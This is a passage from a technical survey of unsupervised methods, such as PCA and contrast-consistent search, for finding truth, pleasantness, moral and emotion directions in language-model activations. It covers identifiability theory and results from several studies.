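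The percentages don't carry over to language models, whose training and architecture differ from those of small image networks. The seed problem also doesn't affect PCA much, since PCA returns essentially the same line every time, but this repeatability doesn't show that the line matches the concept.

### Information that restores identifiability

Factors are *identifiable* if the distribution of the data determines them, apart from harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling. Later work has found many ways to make factors identifiable, and each adds information or an assumption.

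The most direct thing to add to unlabelled data is a few labels. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained more than 52,000 models on four of the image datasets and found that 100 labelled images, between 0.01% and 0.5% of a dataset, were enough to pick out good models. Sorting each factor's values into at most five bins or replacing 10% of the values at random did little harm. Labelling only two of the factors still worked, though less well. Using the 100 labels during training gave better results than using them only to choose among finished models. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply here because the researchers observe some of the factors.

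In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) proved that pairs of images that share some factors and differ in the others can replace labels, provided we know how many factors changed, even if we don't know which. This works in the disc example because changing only the brightness between two pictures leaves z₂ fixed but changes both u₁ and u₂. The rival program would never produce such a pair by changing one of its own factors at a time. The theorem assumes continuous factors with identical distributions and a smooth, invertible process for generating the images. It also requires the shared factors to vary from pair to pair, so that every factor has some chance of being the only one held fixed in both of two randomly chosen pairs.

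Contrast pairs don't meet this last condition. In every pair of the dataset, the final word and the truth value change together, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the two can be separated. Burns and colleagues separate them by subtracting the averages, but this works only if the final word has the same effect in every text. The kind of pairing also affects what can be learned. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) shows that pairs sharing a chosen factor guarantee that the corresponding part of the representation stays fixed when the factor does, while pairs differing only in that factor guarantee that changing it leaves the rest of the representation unchanged.

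An *intervention* changes the process that generates the data, for example by holding one factor at a fixed value. Ahuja, Mahajan and Wang (2022) proved in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* that perfect interventions of this kind identify the factors even if the factors depend on one another, which the previous results did not allow. With imperfect interventions, each estimated factor may remain mixed with a few others. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions* (2023) gives a guarantee for linear mixtures if there is an intervention on every factor. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) shows that, for two factors, unaltered data and one perfect intervention per factor are enough, even if the researcher does not know which intervention affected which factor. Rewriting texts to change only their sentiment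 is a similar approach, though most rewrites will change something else too.

Other results restrict the process itself. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) assumes *structural sparsity*, roughly that each factor influences only some of the observed variables, in a suitable pattern. Rotating the factors would spread their influence across more variables, so the assumption rules out such rotations, even when the factors are normally distributed. The paper acknowledges that the assumption can fail. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) covers data with more observed variables than factors and shows that, if some factors violate the assumptions, the others can still be identifiable.

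*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) assumes instead that small changes in different factors move the output in perpendicular directions, and presents its result as a direct challenge to the impossibility theorem. That seems too strong, because the theorem concerns arbitrary generating processes, and Locatello and colleagues had said that suitable structure might make the task possible. In the special case where the process preserves all angles, the paper's condition reduces to that of linear ICA, which cannot identify two normally distributed factors.

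Work on language models has reached similar conclusions with weaker guarantees. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) argues that activations are approximately linear mixtures of the log-probabilities of individual concepts given the model's input. PCA would separate these log-probabilities only if they were uncorrelated, had unequal variances and were mixed along perpendicular directions. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025) notes that several identifiability results for language models identify only the subspace in which the concepts lie. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) explains that if a method recovers the concepts only up to an arbitrary linear transformation, each vector it learns may change all of them, which is a problem for anyone who wants to change only one.

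According to *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), fully correlated concepts cannot be separated without further assumptions, but in theory a couple of examples that break the correlation can be enough. If the true statements in a dataset are all cheerful and the false ones all gloomy, adding a few gloomy true statements and cheerful false ones makes it possible in principle to distinguish truth from cheerfulness. These additions would barely change the results of PCA, however, because it works with averages over the whole dataset.

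Most of these theorems recover factors in an arbitrary order, so someone must still recognise which of the recovered factors is truth. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) makes this ambiguity precise for interventions on single factors, where knowing which interventions share a target is equivalent to knowing every target up to renaming.

### The CCS loss

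Burns and colleagues hoped that negation consistency would do the recognising, since they expected few other features of a language model to satisfy it. CCS turns this idea into a loss. After the subtraction of averages, a probe with weights θ and offset b assigns each text the probability

p(x) = σ(θᵀx + b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Let p⁺ be the probability for the "Yes" version of a question and p⁻ the probability for the "No" version. The loss for the question has two terms:

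consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

Training minimises the sum of the two loss terms, averaged over all the questions. To answer a question, one averages the two estimates of "yes", ½[p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)], and compares the result with 0.5. Some examples show why the loss needs both terms.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
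| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe could satisfy the consistency term alone by outputting 0.5 for every text, or the confidence term alone by outputting 0 for every text. The confidence term rewards probabilities near 0 but not near 1. If a probe must give the same output k for every text, the combined loss is (2k − 1)² + k², which reaches its minimum of 0.2 at k = 0.4. Farquhar and colleagues saw no reason for this downward bias and replaced min(p⁺, p⁻) in the confidence term with min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻), which treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike.

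### Any property of the questions will do

Farquhar and colleagues' first theorem states that every yes/no property of the questions attains the lowest possible CCS loss. Let h be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the others, and consider a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Substitution gives

consistency = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0,

confidence = [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0,

where the second line uses the fact that h is 0 or 1. Both terms are squares, so no probe can do better. The prediction is ½[h + 1 − (1 − h)] = h, so the probe classifies questions by the property and ignores their answers. For a concrete case, let h be 1 when the question is about cats.

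| Question | Right answer | h | p⁺ | p⁻ | Loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Are cats reptiles? | No | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Are snakes mammals? | No | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Are snakes reptiles? | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |

There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to assign yes and no to four questions. Only one is correct, but all 16 have a loss of zero, including those that get half the answers wrong.

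A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, because σ only approaches these values. The second theorem therefore covers any probe, however close its outputs are to 0.5, and any classifier g. It constructs a new probe that keeps the original probabilities where the original probe's answer agrees with g, and replaces p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ where it disagrees. The new probe classifies the questions as g does and has exactly the same loss as the original.

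For example, the pair (0.9, 0.2) gives "yes" a probability of 0.85. The replacement changes the pair to (0.1, 0.8) and the probability to 0.15. The consistency term stays at 0.01, since (0.9 − 0.8)² = (0.1 − 0.2)² = 0.01. The corrected confidence term is the square of the smallest of 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.8, and it also stays the same because the replacement only reorders these four numbers. Burns and colleagues' original confidence term would change from 0.2² = 0.04 to 0.1² = 0.01. Reversing every question gives the probe 1 − p, which is the original probe with the signs of θ and b changed. The sign that CCS leaves open is therefore a special case of the theorem.

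Farquhar and colleagues compare their result to the one about disentangled factors, but theirs is narrower in one respect. If two generating processes produce identical data, no method that has only those data can tell them apart, but two probes with the same CCS loss might well differ on some other criterion, such as the variance that PCA on paired differences maximises.

### What a linear probe can express

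Both theorems show that suitable probes exist as functions from texts to probabilities. CCS may not be able to find them, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, because its probe is linear in the activations and its training procedure is biased towards certain solutions, such as high-variance directions.

If the activations in the cat example have only two axes, one for the topic and one for the final word, subtracting the averages removes the final word. The two versions of a question then have identical activations, so p⁺ = p⁻ for every linear probe, and the original loss can't fall below 0.2. The perfect probe in the table doesn't exist in this model because it would need a direction for the combination of topic and ending, high for cats with "Yes" and snakes with "No" and low for the other two kinds of text.

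Truth is also a combination of this sort. A text such as "Are cats reptiles? No" is true because its ending matches the correct answer to its question, so the model needs a direction that represents this match. The correct answers form one answer key and h forms another, and the theorems show that the loss doesn't favour one key over another. A linear probe can use a key systematically only if the model's activations encode whether the ending agrees with it. Later experiments with planted random words show that this happens even for properties unrelated to the question, though it would be odd for a model to do it for arbitrary keys.

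With enough dimensions, a linear probe can also fit a key that the model doesn't represent. After the subtraction, the activations of n pairs span at most 2n − 2 dimensions. If they span all of these, a linear probe can bring the training loss arbitrarily close to zero for any key that isn't the same for every question, including one drawn at random. For 600 questions in a single phrasing, this takes 1,198 dimensions, fewer than many language models have. Burns and colleagues trained on 600 questions for most datasets but used about nine phrasings at once, which makes such a fit harder. Testing on held-out questions can reveal a random key, because the probe would fail on them, but it can't reveal a wrong key that the model represents consistently.

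### How many answer keys does a model hold?

The theorems therefore do not refute a modest form of Burns and colleagues' original claim, which was about what real models are likely to contain. A loss with countless optimal solutions could still be useful if only a few of them correspond to anything in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues report that Burns made this reply in 2022, arguing that there will be some truth-like features besides the model's knowledge, but few enough to list, and that one can then identify the right one.

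If the list is short, choosing from it should take few labels. Suppose there are sixteen candidates, and people can find questions with known answers that half of the remaining candidates get wrong. Each question halves the list, so four questions leave one candidate. This resembles the finding that 100 labels are enough to choose a good model from a batch of image networks trained without labels.

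An experiment by Burns and colleagues offers some support. They put wrongly answered questions before each prompt, so that a model imitating its context would keep answering wrongly. Most of their models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS, applied to the same model's activations, went from 82.1% to 83.8%. At least in this case, CCS did not switch to giving the wrong answers that a model imitating the prompt would give.

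Farquhar and colleagues doubt that only a few concepts satisfy negation consistency. A language model has to predict text by all sorts of people, so it helps to represent what different political groups, cultures, superstitious people and celebrities believe. Each set of beliefs, if reasonably coherent, satisfies negation consistency as well as truth does. Adding further consistency requirements to the loss might exclude random words, but probably not beliefs. They cite earlier work by Roger, who built several different probes with low loss and high accuracy, as evidence that CCS has more than one solution in practice. Since those probes were all accurate, however, they may be variations on one concept, and they don't show how many different sets of beliefs a model represents.

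Neither side has counted the candidates, and their number may not be the main difficulty. Candidates are easy to tell apart if they disagree on questions people can answer. But the model's representation of what is true and its representation of what a well-informed person believes would agree on nearly all of those questions. They would differ mainly where the model has information that people lack, and nobody has labels for those questions.

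## Wellbeing and the first principal component of sentence embeddings

Pleasantness is easier to check than truth, because people can usually say which of two everyday events is more pleasant, and they mostly agree. Freire and colleagues could therefore test a direction found without labels against thousands of human labels. They ran their experiments in the winter of 2022–23, before OpenAI released GPT-4, so their accuracies are a poor guide to how well current models judge pleasantness. The experiments still raise the question of why the largest variation in an embedding should match a human ranking.

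### The scenarios

The event descriptions come from ETHICS, a benchmark that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. ETHICS has separate parts for justice, virtue, duties, commonsense morality and utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize everyone's wellbeing. The utilitarianism part uses pleasantness as a proxy for wellbeing because pleasure and pain strongly affect it.

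The crowdworkers ranked their scenarios by how pleasant a typical American would think each was for the person in it. Seven other crowdworkers then checked each pair of neighbouring scenarios, and the researchers kept a set only if a majority agreed with every comparison in it. They asked for rankings because a utility scale has no natural zero or unit, and a coarse rating scale would not separate scenarios that are almost equally good. In some sets, the scenarios share their first sentence. In one pair, the narrator buys a new toothbrush, and the bristles either feel soft or hurt their gums.

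The dataset has about 23,000 pairs: 14,000 for training, 5,000 for testing and 4,000 in a separate set called Hard Test. To build Hard Test, the researchers trained two small language models on four fifths of the candidate pairs and tested them on the rest. They repeated this with five different splits and chose the pairs on which the models did worst, so that Hard Test would contain few pairs that a model can classify from superficial cues.

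### One component against a fine-tuned model

Freire and colleagues embedded each training scenario, standardised the embeddings and applied PCA. They computed the components from the individual scenarios in single mode, and from the differences between the two embeddings of each pair in paired mode. In both modes, if x and y are the standardised embeddings of two scenarios, the final score for the pair is w · (x − y) for some vector w, apart from a constant. The modes therefore differ only in the data that determine w and the scaling.

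Swapping the two scenarios negates the difference, so if the training pairs come in both orders, the logistic regression should learn a threshold close to zero. The labels then contribute little more than the sign of the component.

The best-known result comes from text-embedding-ada-002, an OpenAI embedding model, in single mode with no wording added to the scenario. The first principal component of its embeddings ranked 73.9% of the test pairs correctly. The table compares this result with those of models that Hendrycks and colleagues had trained on all the training labels.

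| Classifier | What it learned from the labels | Test | Hard Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First component of text-embedding-ada-002 | Sign and threshold | 73.9% | not reported |
| Averaged word vectors | A linear function | 67.9% | 42.6% |
| BERT-large | All the model's weights | 74.6% | 49.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | All the model's weights | 79.5% | 62.9% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | All the model's weights | 81.9% | 67.4% |

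Freire and colleagues were surprised that the first component came so close to BERT-large, a language model that Google released in 2018. The gap of 0.7 percentage points is within sampling error for 5,000 pairs. But the embedding model is newer than BERT-large, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy PCA lost by ignoring the labels. A supervised classifier on embeddings is a better reference. The best one in the study, a logistic regression on 300 components, reached 81.84%. The first component's accuracy is about three quarters of the way from chance to that figure.

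The study tested up to 140 combinations of fourteen models, five prompt templates and two modes, and 73.9% is among the best results. With 5,000 test pairs, an uninformative direction could not come near that accuracy even in the best combination. However, a researcher without labels would not have known which combination to pick.

### Pairs, prompts and model size

Freire and colleagues expected paired mode to do better, since people find it easier to compare two events than to rate one. Its average accuracy was at least as high in every model family, but the gain was small, and they drew only a "low-confidence conclusion" in its favour. The gain may be small because only some pairs share a first sentence. Subtraction removes the toothbrush from the two toothbrush scenarios, but when two scenarios have unrelated subjects, both subjects remain in the difference.

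The team's first write-up, *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings*, from September 2023, reports a larger advantage for pairing, with best results of 73.7% in paired mode and 68.4% in single mode. That version had seven templates, two of which put both scenarios into one prompt, for example by joining them with "is more pleasant than". For these templates, the model processed each pair in both orders, and PCA used the difference between the two activations. The later paper dropped them. Its 73.9% in single mode is 5.5 points above the earlier best for that mode, although the model and the bare template were the same, so implementation details can evidently matter as much as the choice between single and paired mode.

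The two versions also describe the effect of the prompt differently. The first calls it substantial and notes that a template that helps one model can harm another. The second finds that most templates perform similarly on average, but that accuracy varies more across prompts when the classifier uses fewer components. This would be expected if wording changes which concept has the largest variance, because logistic regression on 300 components can use pleasantness wherever it ranks among them, while a one-component classifier can use it only if it ranks first.

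The same reasoning may explain why larger models sometimes did worse with one component. Larger models in a family did at least as well as smaller ones with 300 components, but with one component, larger models in Microsoft's DeBERTa family of language models sometimes did worse than smaller ones, and the whole family did only slightly better than guessing. The larger DeBERTa models probably represent pleasantness at least as well as the smaller ones but represent something else with greater variance. A shortage of texts is an unlikely cause, because the researchers had about 14,000 training pairs and DeBERTa's activations have at most 1,024 dimensions.

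### Wellbeing, sentiment or something narrower

The labels record which of two events is more pleasant for one person. Freire and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out long-term effects and much else about wellbeing. A commenter on the 2023 write-up called the dataset an extremely simplified model of human values, and argued that finding a direction for it is no more relevant to AI alignment than finding one for how much something resembles a chair. One of the researchers replied that how well models represent utilitarian judgments is an empirical question. He added that he did not know whether a model's knowledge of wellbeing was robust enough to serve as an optimisation target.

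Ranking test pairs correctly may not show that a model represents wellbeing. RoBERTa-large, after training on the same labels, ranks more test pairs correctly than the first component of text-embedding-ada-002 does. Hendrycks and colleagues inspected the utilities it assigned. "My cup is half full" received 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" received −1.7. The model assigned a higher utility to winning $100,000 than to winning $101,000, and a higher utility to the death of everyone on Earth than to the narrator's having a severe car accident.

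The direction may also track the tone of the wording, which usually agrees with the pleasantness of the event. If the two agree in 74% of the test pairs, a perfect detector of tone would match the study's main result without representing the events. The word-averaging baseline makes this plausible, since it ignores word order and still gets 67.9%. In some pairs, though, tone can't identify the more pleasant scenario. The apple and Tide pod scenarios differ only in what the narrator ate, and another pair differs only in whether the narrator learns of a cancer diagnosis on a birthday or at a wedding. Freire and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for such pairs.

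Freire and colleagues used only the ordinary test set, but Hard Test would have been a convenient way to check whether the direction relies on the same cues as word averaging and BERT-large. Both models score below chance on Hard Test, partly because Hendrycks and colleagues selected pairs that small models get wrong. A direction that relied on the same cues would probably score below chance too.

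A stricter control would vary tone and pleasantness independently, with scenarios such as "The terrible pain in my back finally stopped" and "Everyone laughed happily at the photo that humiliated me". The study included no such control, so we can't tell whether the first component follows pleasantness, tone or a mixture of the two. It also didn't apply the direction to other collections of text, and it left the other four parts of ETHICS to future work.

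Repeating the analysis on other text collections would also show how much the match depends on the choice of items, which Freire and colleagues themselves count as a form of supervision. In a sample of news articles, the first component of the same model's embeddings might well track subject or style.

High accuracy also doesn't show that a model uses the direction. *Representation Engineering* (2023) compared several ways of finding a utility direction from the same ETHICS data. The researchers cut 250 test scenarios off in the middle and had a language model complete them while they pushed its activations towards higher or lower utility. The direction from logistic regression classified the test scenarios best but hardly changed the completions. Agreement between methods doesn't show that a model uses a direction either. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis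 Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) measures the angles between utility directions that different methods extract from 20, 50 or 100 ETHICS pairs, but two methods can agree closely because both picked up the tone of the scenarios.

### A moral direction from chosen verbs

An older study shows the effect of item selection more clearly, because its researchers repeated their PCA on randomly chosen items. *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2021) looked for a direction that separates what one should do from what one shouldn't. The group's earlier paper, *BERT has a Moral Compass* (2019), had already taken the first principal component of a chosen list of actions as the moral axis.

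The dataset combined verbs that an earlier method had scored as very positive or very negative with some neutral verbs, for a total of 54 according to the paper's methods section and 64 according to its supplement. The earlier method compared the embedding of a question such as "Should I lie?" with those of a "yes" and a "no" answer. Each verb was put into ten question templates, and PCA was run on the verbs' average embeddings from a version of BERT adapted to represent whole sentences.

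The first component accounted for 25.64% of the variance. To test it, the researchers asked 29 students and 234 crowdworkers to answer 117 questions, such as whether one should kill people or kill time. The component's scores correlated at 0.78 with the students' answers and 0.79 with the crowdworkers'. The correlations for the second and third components were near zero. The researchers then repeated the analysis with three sets of 64 verbs, drawn at random from the thousand most common English verbs.

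| Verbs used for PCA | Variance of the first component | Correlation with human answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen for their moral scores | 25.64% | 0.78 |
| Random set 1 | 14.59% | 0.64 |
| Random set 2 | 15.48% | 0.60 |
| Random set 3 | 14.11% | −0.01 |

All four rows used the same model and templates. With the third random set, which includes "knit", "telephone" and "evaluate", the first component was unrelated to people's moral answers, even though the set also includes "kill". The first two random sets did fairly well, although their verbs weren't chosen for moral content. The templates may have helped, since they put every verb in questions about whether one should or may do something. The exact choice of charged verbs seems to matter less. A second list of positive and negative verbs, which shared none with the first, gave a component whose scores correlated at 0.92 with those of the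 original.

Schramowski and colleagues also tested their direction on new text, which the wellbeing study did not do. They used 966 pairs of actions from the commonsense morality part of ETHICS, such as shooting at a paper target and shooting at a person. The direction scored the acceptable action higher in 84.16% of the pairs, without any training on that dataset. Because the direction was derived from single verbs, features peculiar to the verb list are unlikely to explain this result.

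The direction may still track pleasantness more than morality. The positive verbs include "relax", "cuddle" and "enjoy", which are pleasant but hardly duties, and the negative ones include "torture" and "traumatize", which are both wrong and unpleasant. Separating the two concepts would require examples of unpleasant duties and enjoyable wrongs. The model's errors don't show which concept the direction tracks. On a scale from −1 to 1, the model gave eating meat −0.6, compared with the crowdworkers' average of 0.8, and helping old people only 0.1, compared with their average of 0.9.

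The direction also depended on the embedding model. With Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, the first component explained 12.11% of the variance and the second 7.86%, and the researchers found no single moral direction.

### Emotions

Studies of emotion average over many texts before applying PCA to reduce unrelated variation. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 short stories, twelve for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics. They averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion, subtracted the overall average, and applied PCA to the resulting 171 vectors. Every emotion was paired with the same topics, so the averaging removes most of the variance due to topic. This procedure uses the emotions' names as labels but no information about which emotions are pleasant.

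The first component accounted for about 27% of the variance and correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of pleasure, which were available for 45 of the emotions. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the analysis on Gemma 2 27B, a Google model without chat training, using new stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first component accounted for 26.7% of the variance and correlated at 0.72 with the ratings. The 95% confidence interval for this correlation, 0.54 to 0.85, includes 0.81, so the difference between the two studies could be due to chance.

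The second component correlated at 0.67 with human ratings of *arousal*, the contrast between agitated and calm emotions. This match depended on the list of emotions, and it disappeared when Hollowell recomputed the components from the 45 rated emotions alone. The match between pleasantness and the first component was stable when the list or the layer changed.

Some of that match comes from the choice of words. At the model's input, where each token has the same vector in every context, the correlation with pleasure ratings was already 0.48. The stories were supposed to avoid naming their emotion, and none of the 300 that Hollowell checked by hand named it, but a story about grief still uses different words from a story about joy. The correlation is considerably higher in later layers. A comparable baseline for the wellbeing study would apply PCA to averaged word vectors, without labels,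 to show how much of the 73.9% can be obtained before a model combines the words.

Earlier research gives reason to expect pleasantness to come first. Hollowell notes that Osgood and colleagues found in 1957 that evaluation, roughly good against bad, was a leading factor in people's judgments of word meaning. In 2016, Hollis and Westbury found valence, the psychologists' term for pleasantness, among the leading components of word embeddings. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) reports a similar pattern when PCA is applied to ratings instead of activations. People and language models rated emotional situations on many scales, and pleasantness and enjoyment dominated the first component for both. Pleasantness is therefore unusually easy for PCA to find, so finding it is weak evidence that PCA will find other concepts.

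Two further studies support the link between emotion representations and human ratings but don't test the first component. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) arranged emotions on a plane by the distances between their representations. The arrangement matched human ratings of valence and arousal in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B and 17 of 32 layers of Mistral-7B. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) built emotion maps from a language model's learned features and found that all three dimensions of the maps correlated with both valence and arousal. Valence could be present in such maps without being the largest source of variation.

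*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) examined the first component in two smaller open models, Apertus 8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each model processed its own stories and the other's. The first component aligned with human valence ratings in both models, and the overall arrangement of the emotions was similar whichever model had written the stories. But the valence direction was cleaner with Gemma's stories in both models, so its quality depended on which model wrote the stories as well as which model read them.

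## True and false statements: where truth ranks among the components

Pleasantness often accounts for the largest variation in text about events and emotions, but the rank of truth is less predictable. Researchers have found truth in the first, second and fourth principal components, and its rank can change from one token to the next in the same statements.

### Ten datasets of contrast pairs

Burns and colleagues used ten labelled datasets published by other researchers to test CCS and PCA on paired differences. Two contain reviews to classify as positive or negative, two contain texts to sort by topic, and two test logical inference. The others cover causes and effects (COPA), story endings, yes/no questions and physical common sense. A text counts as true if the answer at its end is correct, so a favourable film review followed by "positive" is true. Burns and colleagues recorded the last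 layer's activations at the last token in six language models.

The table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over datasets and phrasings. For the models' own answers, the researchers shifted each model's threshold so that the model gave both answers equally often.

| Model | Own answers | CCS | PCA on paired differences | Logistic regression with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 65.7 | 79.8 |
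| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 89.8 |
| Mean of these five | 67.2 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 83.7 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 65.3 | 90.5 |

On the five-model average, PCA reaches 98% of CCS's accuracy, or 95% of its margin over chance. Some of the gap may come from the threshold, because CCS fits an offset while PCA splits at zero. Once the contrast pairs exist, then, a standard method can find the direction, and the logical consistency that motivated the CCS loss adds little.

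Burns and colleagues left T0 out of the average because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. T0 is an exception, because PCA fell 12 points behind CCS on it. A third method, which searches for a direction along which the paired differences form two clusters, reached 79.0%. The differences therefore contained a more accurate direction than the one with the greatest variance.

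An average of 70% could mean 70% on every dataset, or 95% on some and chance on the rest. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) gives a reason to expect uneven results. Even after the effect of the answer's wording is removed, the most salient remaining difference may not be knowledge.

### Statements written to vary in little but truth

Pairing cancels unwanted variation by subtraction, but a dataset can also be built without it. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses sets of short factual statements, each set limited to one topic and one template. One set uses the template "The city of [city] is in [country]", and others cover translations of Spanish words or comparisons of two numbers. Marks and Tegmark chose uncontroversial facts that the models very likely knew, so that a failure would reflect the representation rather than ignorance of the facts.

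*The Geometry of Truth* applies PCA to the activations of Meta's Llama 2 models on individual statements. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, true and false statements separate in plots of the first two components. The first component computed from statements about cities also separates true from false statements in other datasets, including more varied ones that the researchers did not curate. This transfer is better evidence that the component tracks truth than the plots of single datasets, since a quirk of the city template would be unlikely to carry over. However, the plots don't give an accuracy for each component.

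The result depended on the model's size and on which token's activations were read. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the number comparisons clustered by surface features such as the presence of "eighty". Marks and Tegmark read the activations at the full stop, where swapping activations between prompts had affected the model's true-or-false answer. At the last word of the statement, the leading components sometimes tracked the word itself, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

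### Likely text and negated text

Language models learn to predict text, so a supposed truth direction might only separate probable from improbable sentences. This worry is serious for the city statements, whose truth correlates at 0.85 with the log-probability the 70-billion-parameter model assigns to them. For the Spanish translations, the correlation is 0.95.

Marks and Tegmark made two kinds of control. One is a set of 10,000 texts that state no facts and end in either the most likely token or the hundredth most likely one. A direction that represents only probability would separate the two groups. The other control inserts "not" into the factual statements. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the sentence false. Truth and probability correlate at −0.63 for negated city statements and −0.89 for negated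 translations, so a direction that represents only probability would tend to put the false statements on the true side.

At layer 12 of the 13-billion-parameter model, affirmative and negated city statements each separated into true and false, but along roughly perpendicular directions. The two directions were opposite in earlier layers and aligned in later ones. Number comparisons showed a similar change with model size. True and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" in the 13-billion-parameter model, but in a common direction in the largest model.

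Marks and Tegmark explain these patterns by two features that compete for variance. One is truth. The other could be close association, which is high whenever a city appears with its own country. The two agree in affirmative statements and disagree in negated ones. Suppose that truth moves an activation by ±a along one axis and association moves it by ±b along a perpendicular axis. The direction from false to true is then (a, b) for affirmative statements and (a, −b) for negated ones, and the cosine of the angle between them is

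(a² − b²) / (a² + b²).

The cosine is −1 (opposite directions) if only association matters, 0 if the two features are equally strong, and 1 if only truth matters. If truth grew stronger relative to association from early to late layers, that would produce the three stages the researchers saw.

On a dataset of only affirmative statements, PCA returns the mixture (a, b). This direction separates true from false however small a is, because the two features always match in affirmative statements. Perfect accuracy on such a dataset therefore can't show that the direction represents truth.

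### Nine datasets, component by component

Schouten and Bloem measured which component carries the labels, which the plots do not establish. They used layer 16 of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and nine datasets: three from Marks and Tegmark, four from Burns and colleagues, and two that test inferences, EntailmentBank and SNLI. They built contrast pairs for all nine and computed the first five principal components of the paired differences, both at the answer token and at the full stop after it. The table gives the accuracy of each component in per cent.

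| Dataset | Answer token, 1st | Full stop, 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100 | 56 | 52 | 56 | **94** | 55 |
| Spanish translations | 98 | **99** | 51 | 56 | 58 | 61 |
| Cities | 99 | 51 | **97** | 58 | 46 | 59 |
| Amazon reviews | 94 | 53 | **92** | 49 | 54 | 50 |
| IMDB film reviews | 87 | **87** | 51 | 52 | 49 | 53 |
| EntailmentBank | 82 | **86** | 51 | 61 | 59 | 51 |
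| SNLI | 77 | **81** | 67 | 51 | 58 | 50 |
| COPA | 54 | 49 | 46 | 53 | 48 | **65** |
| RTE (inference) | 49 | 58 | **66** | 51 | 59 | 51 |

At the answer token, the first component is at least as accurate as the other four in seven of the nine datasets. The second component is more accurate in COPA and RTE, at 71% and 68%. At the full stop, the first component is the most accurate in only four datasets. The second is the most accurate for cities and Amazon reviews, and the fourth for number comparisons.

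The model still encodes truth at the full stop. On the city statements, where the first component is at chance, CCS scored at least 98% from each of 30 random starting points. The table also shows that truth usually stays close to a single component, even when that component's rank changes. For cities, the second component scores 97%, while the other four score between 46% and 59%. The pattern is less clear for SNLI, where the first and third components both score 77% at the answer token.

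Someone with labels would choose the second component for cities and the fourth for comparisons, but PCA's output alone doesn't indicate which one to choose.

Marks and Tegmark preferred the full stop, while Schouten and Bloem got better first components at the answer token. The findings are compatible because the inputs to PCA differed. In single statements, the last word differs between statements and adds its own variance. Taking the difference within a pair cancels what its two members share, leaving mostly the effect of changing the answer at the answer token.

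High accuracy at the answer token may partly reflect the words themselves. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, a preprint by an independent researcher, Vicidomini (2026) used pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet" in small language models. He took the leading direction of the paired differences without centring them first. When he read activations at the last word, this direction already had an average AUROC of 0.534 at the input, before the model had computed anything. On later layers, it fell short of a supervised probe by only 0.016 on average, compared with 0.094 at the full stop. Vicidomini argues that the last word itself accounts for the difference, since it differs within each pair, so he reads activations at the full stop, where both statements have the same token.

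### What the confidence term does

CCS found truth reliably at the full stop, which is puzzling if truth can rank second or fourth among the components. Schouten and Bloem removed the consistency and confidence terms of the CCS loss in turn, on the five datasets where CCS worked well. Full CCS averaged between 87% and 100% on these datasets, compared with 81% to 100% with only the confidence term and 60% to 70% with only the consistency term.

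The confidence term must do more than stop a probe from outputting 0.5 for everything, which is the standard explanation for including it. The researchers blocked both ways a probe could do this by fixing the length of its weight vector, so that the vector couldn't shrink to zero, and by removing all directions in which the training data don't vary. The consistency term alone still averaged only 58% to 77%.

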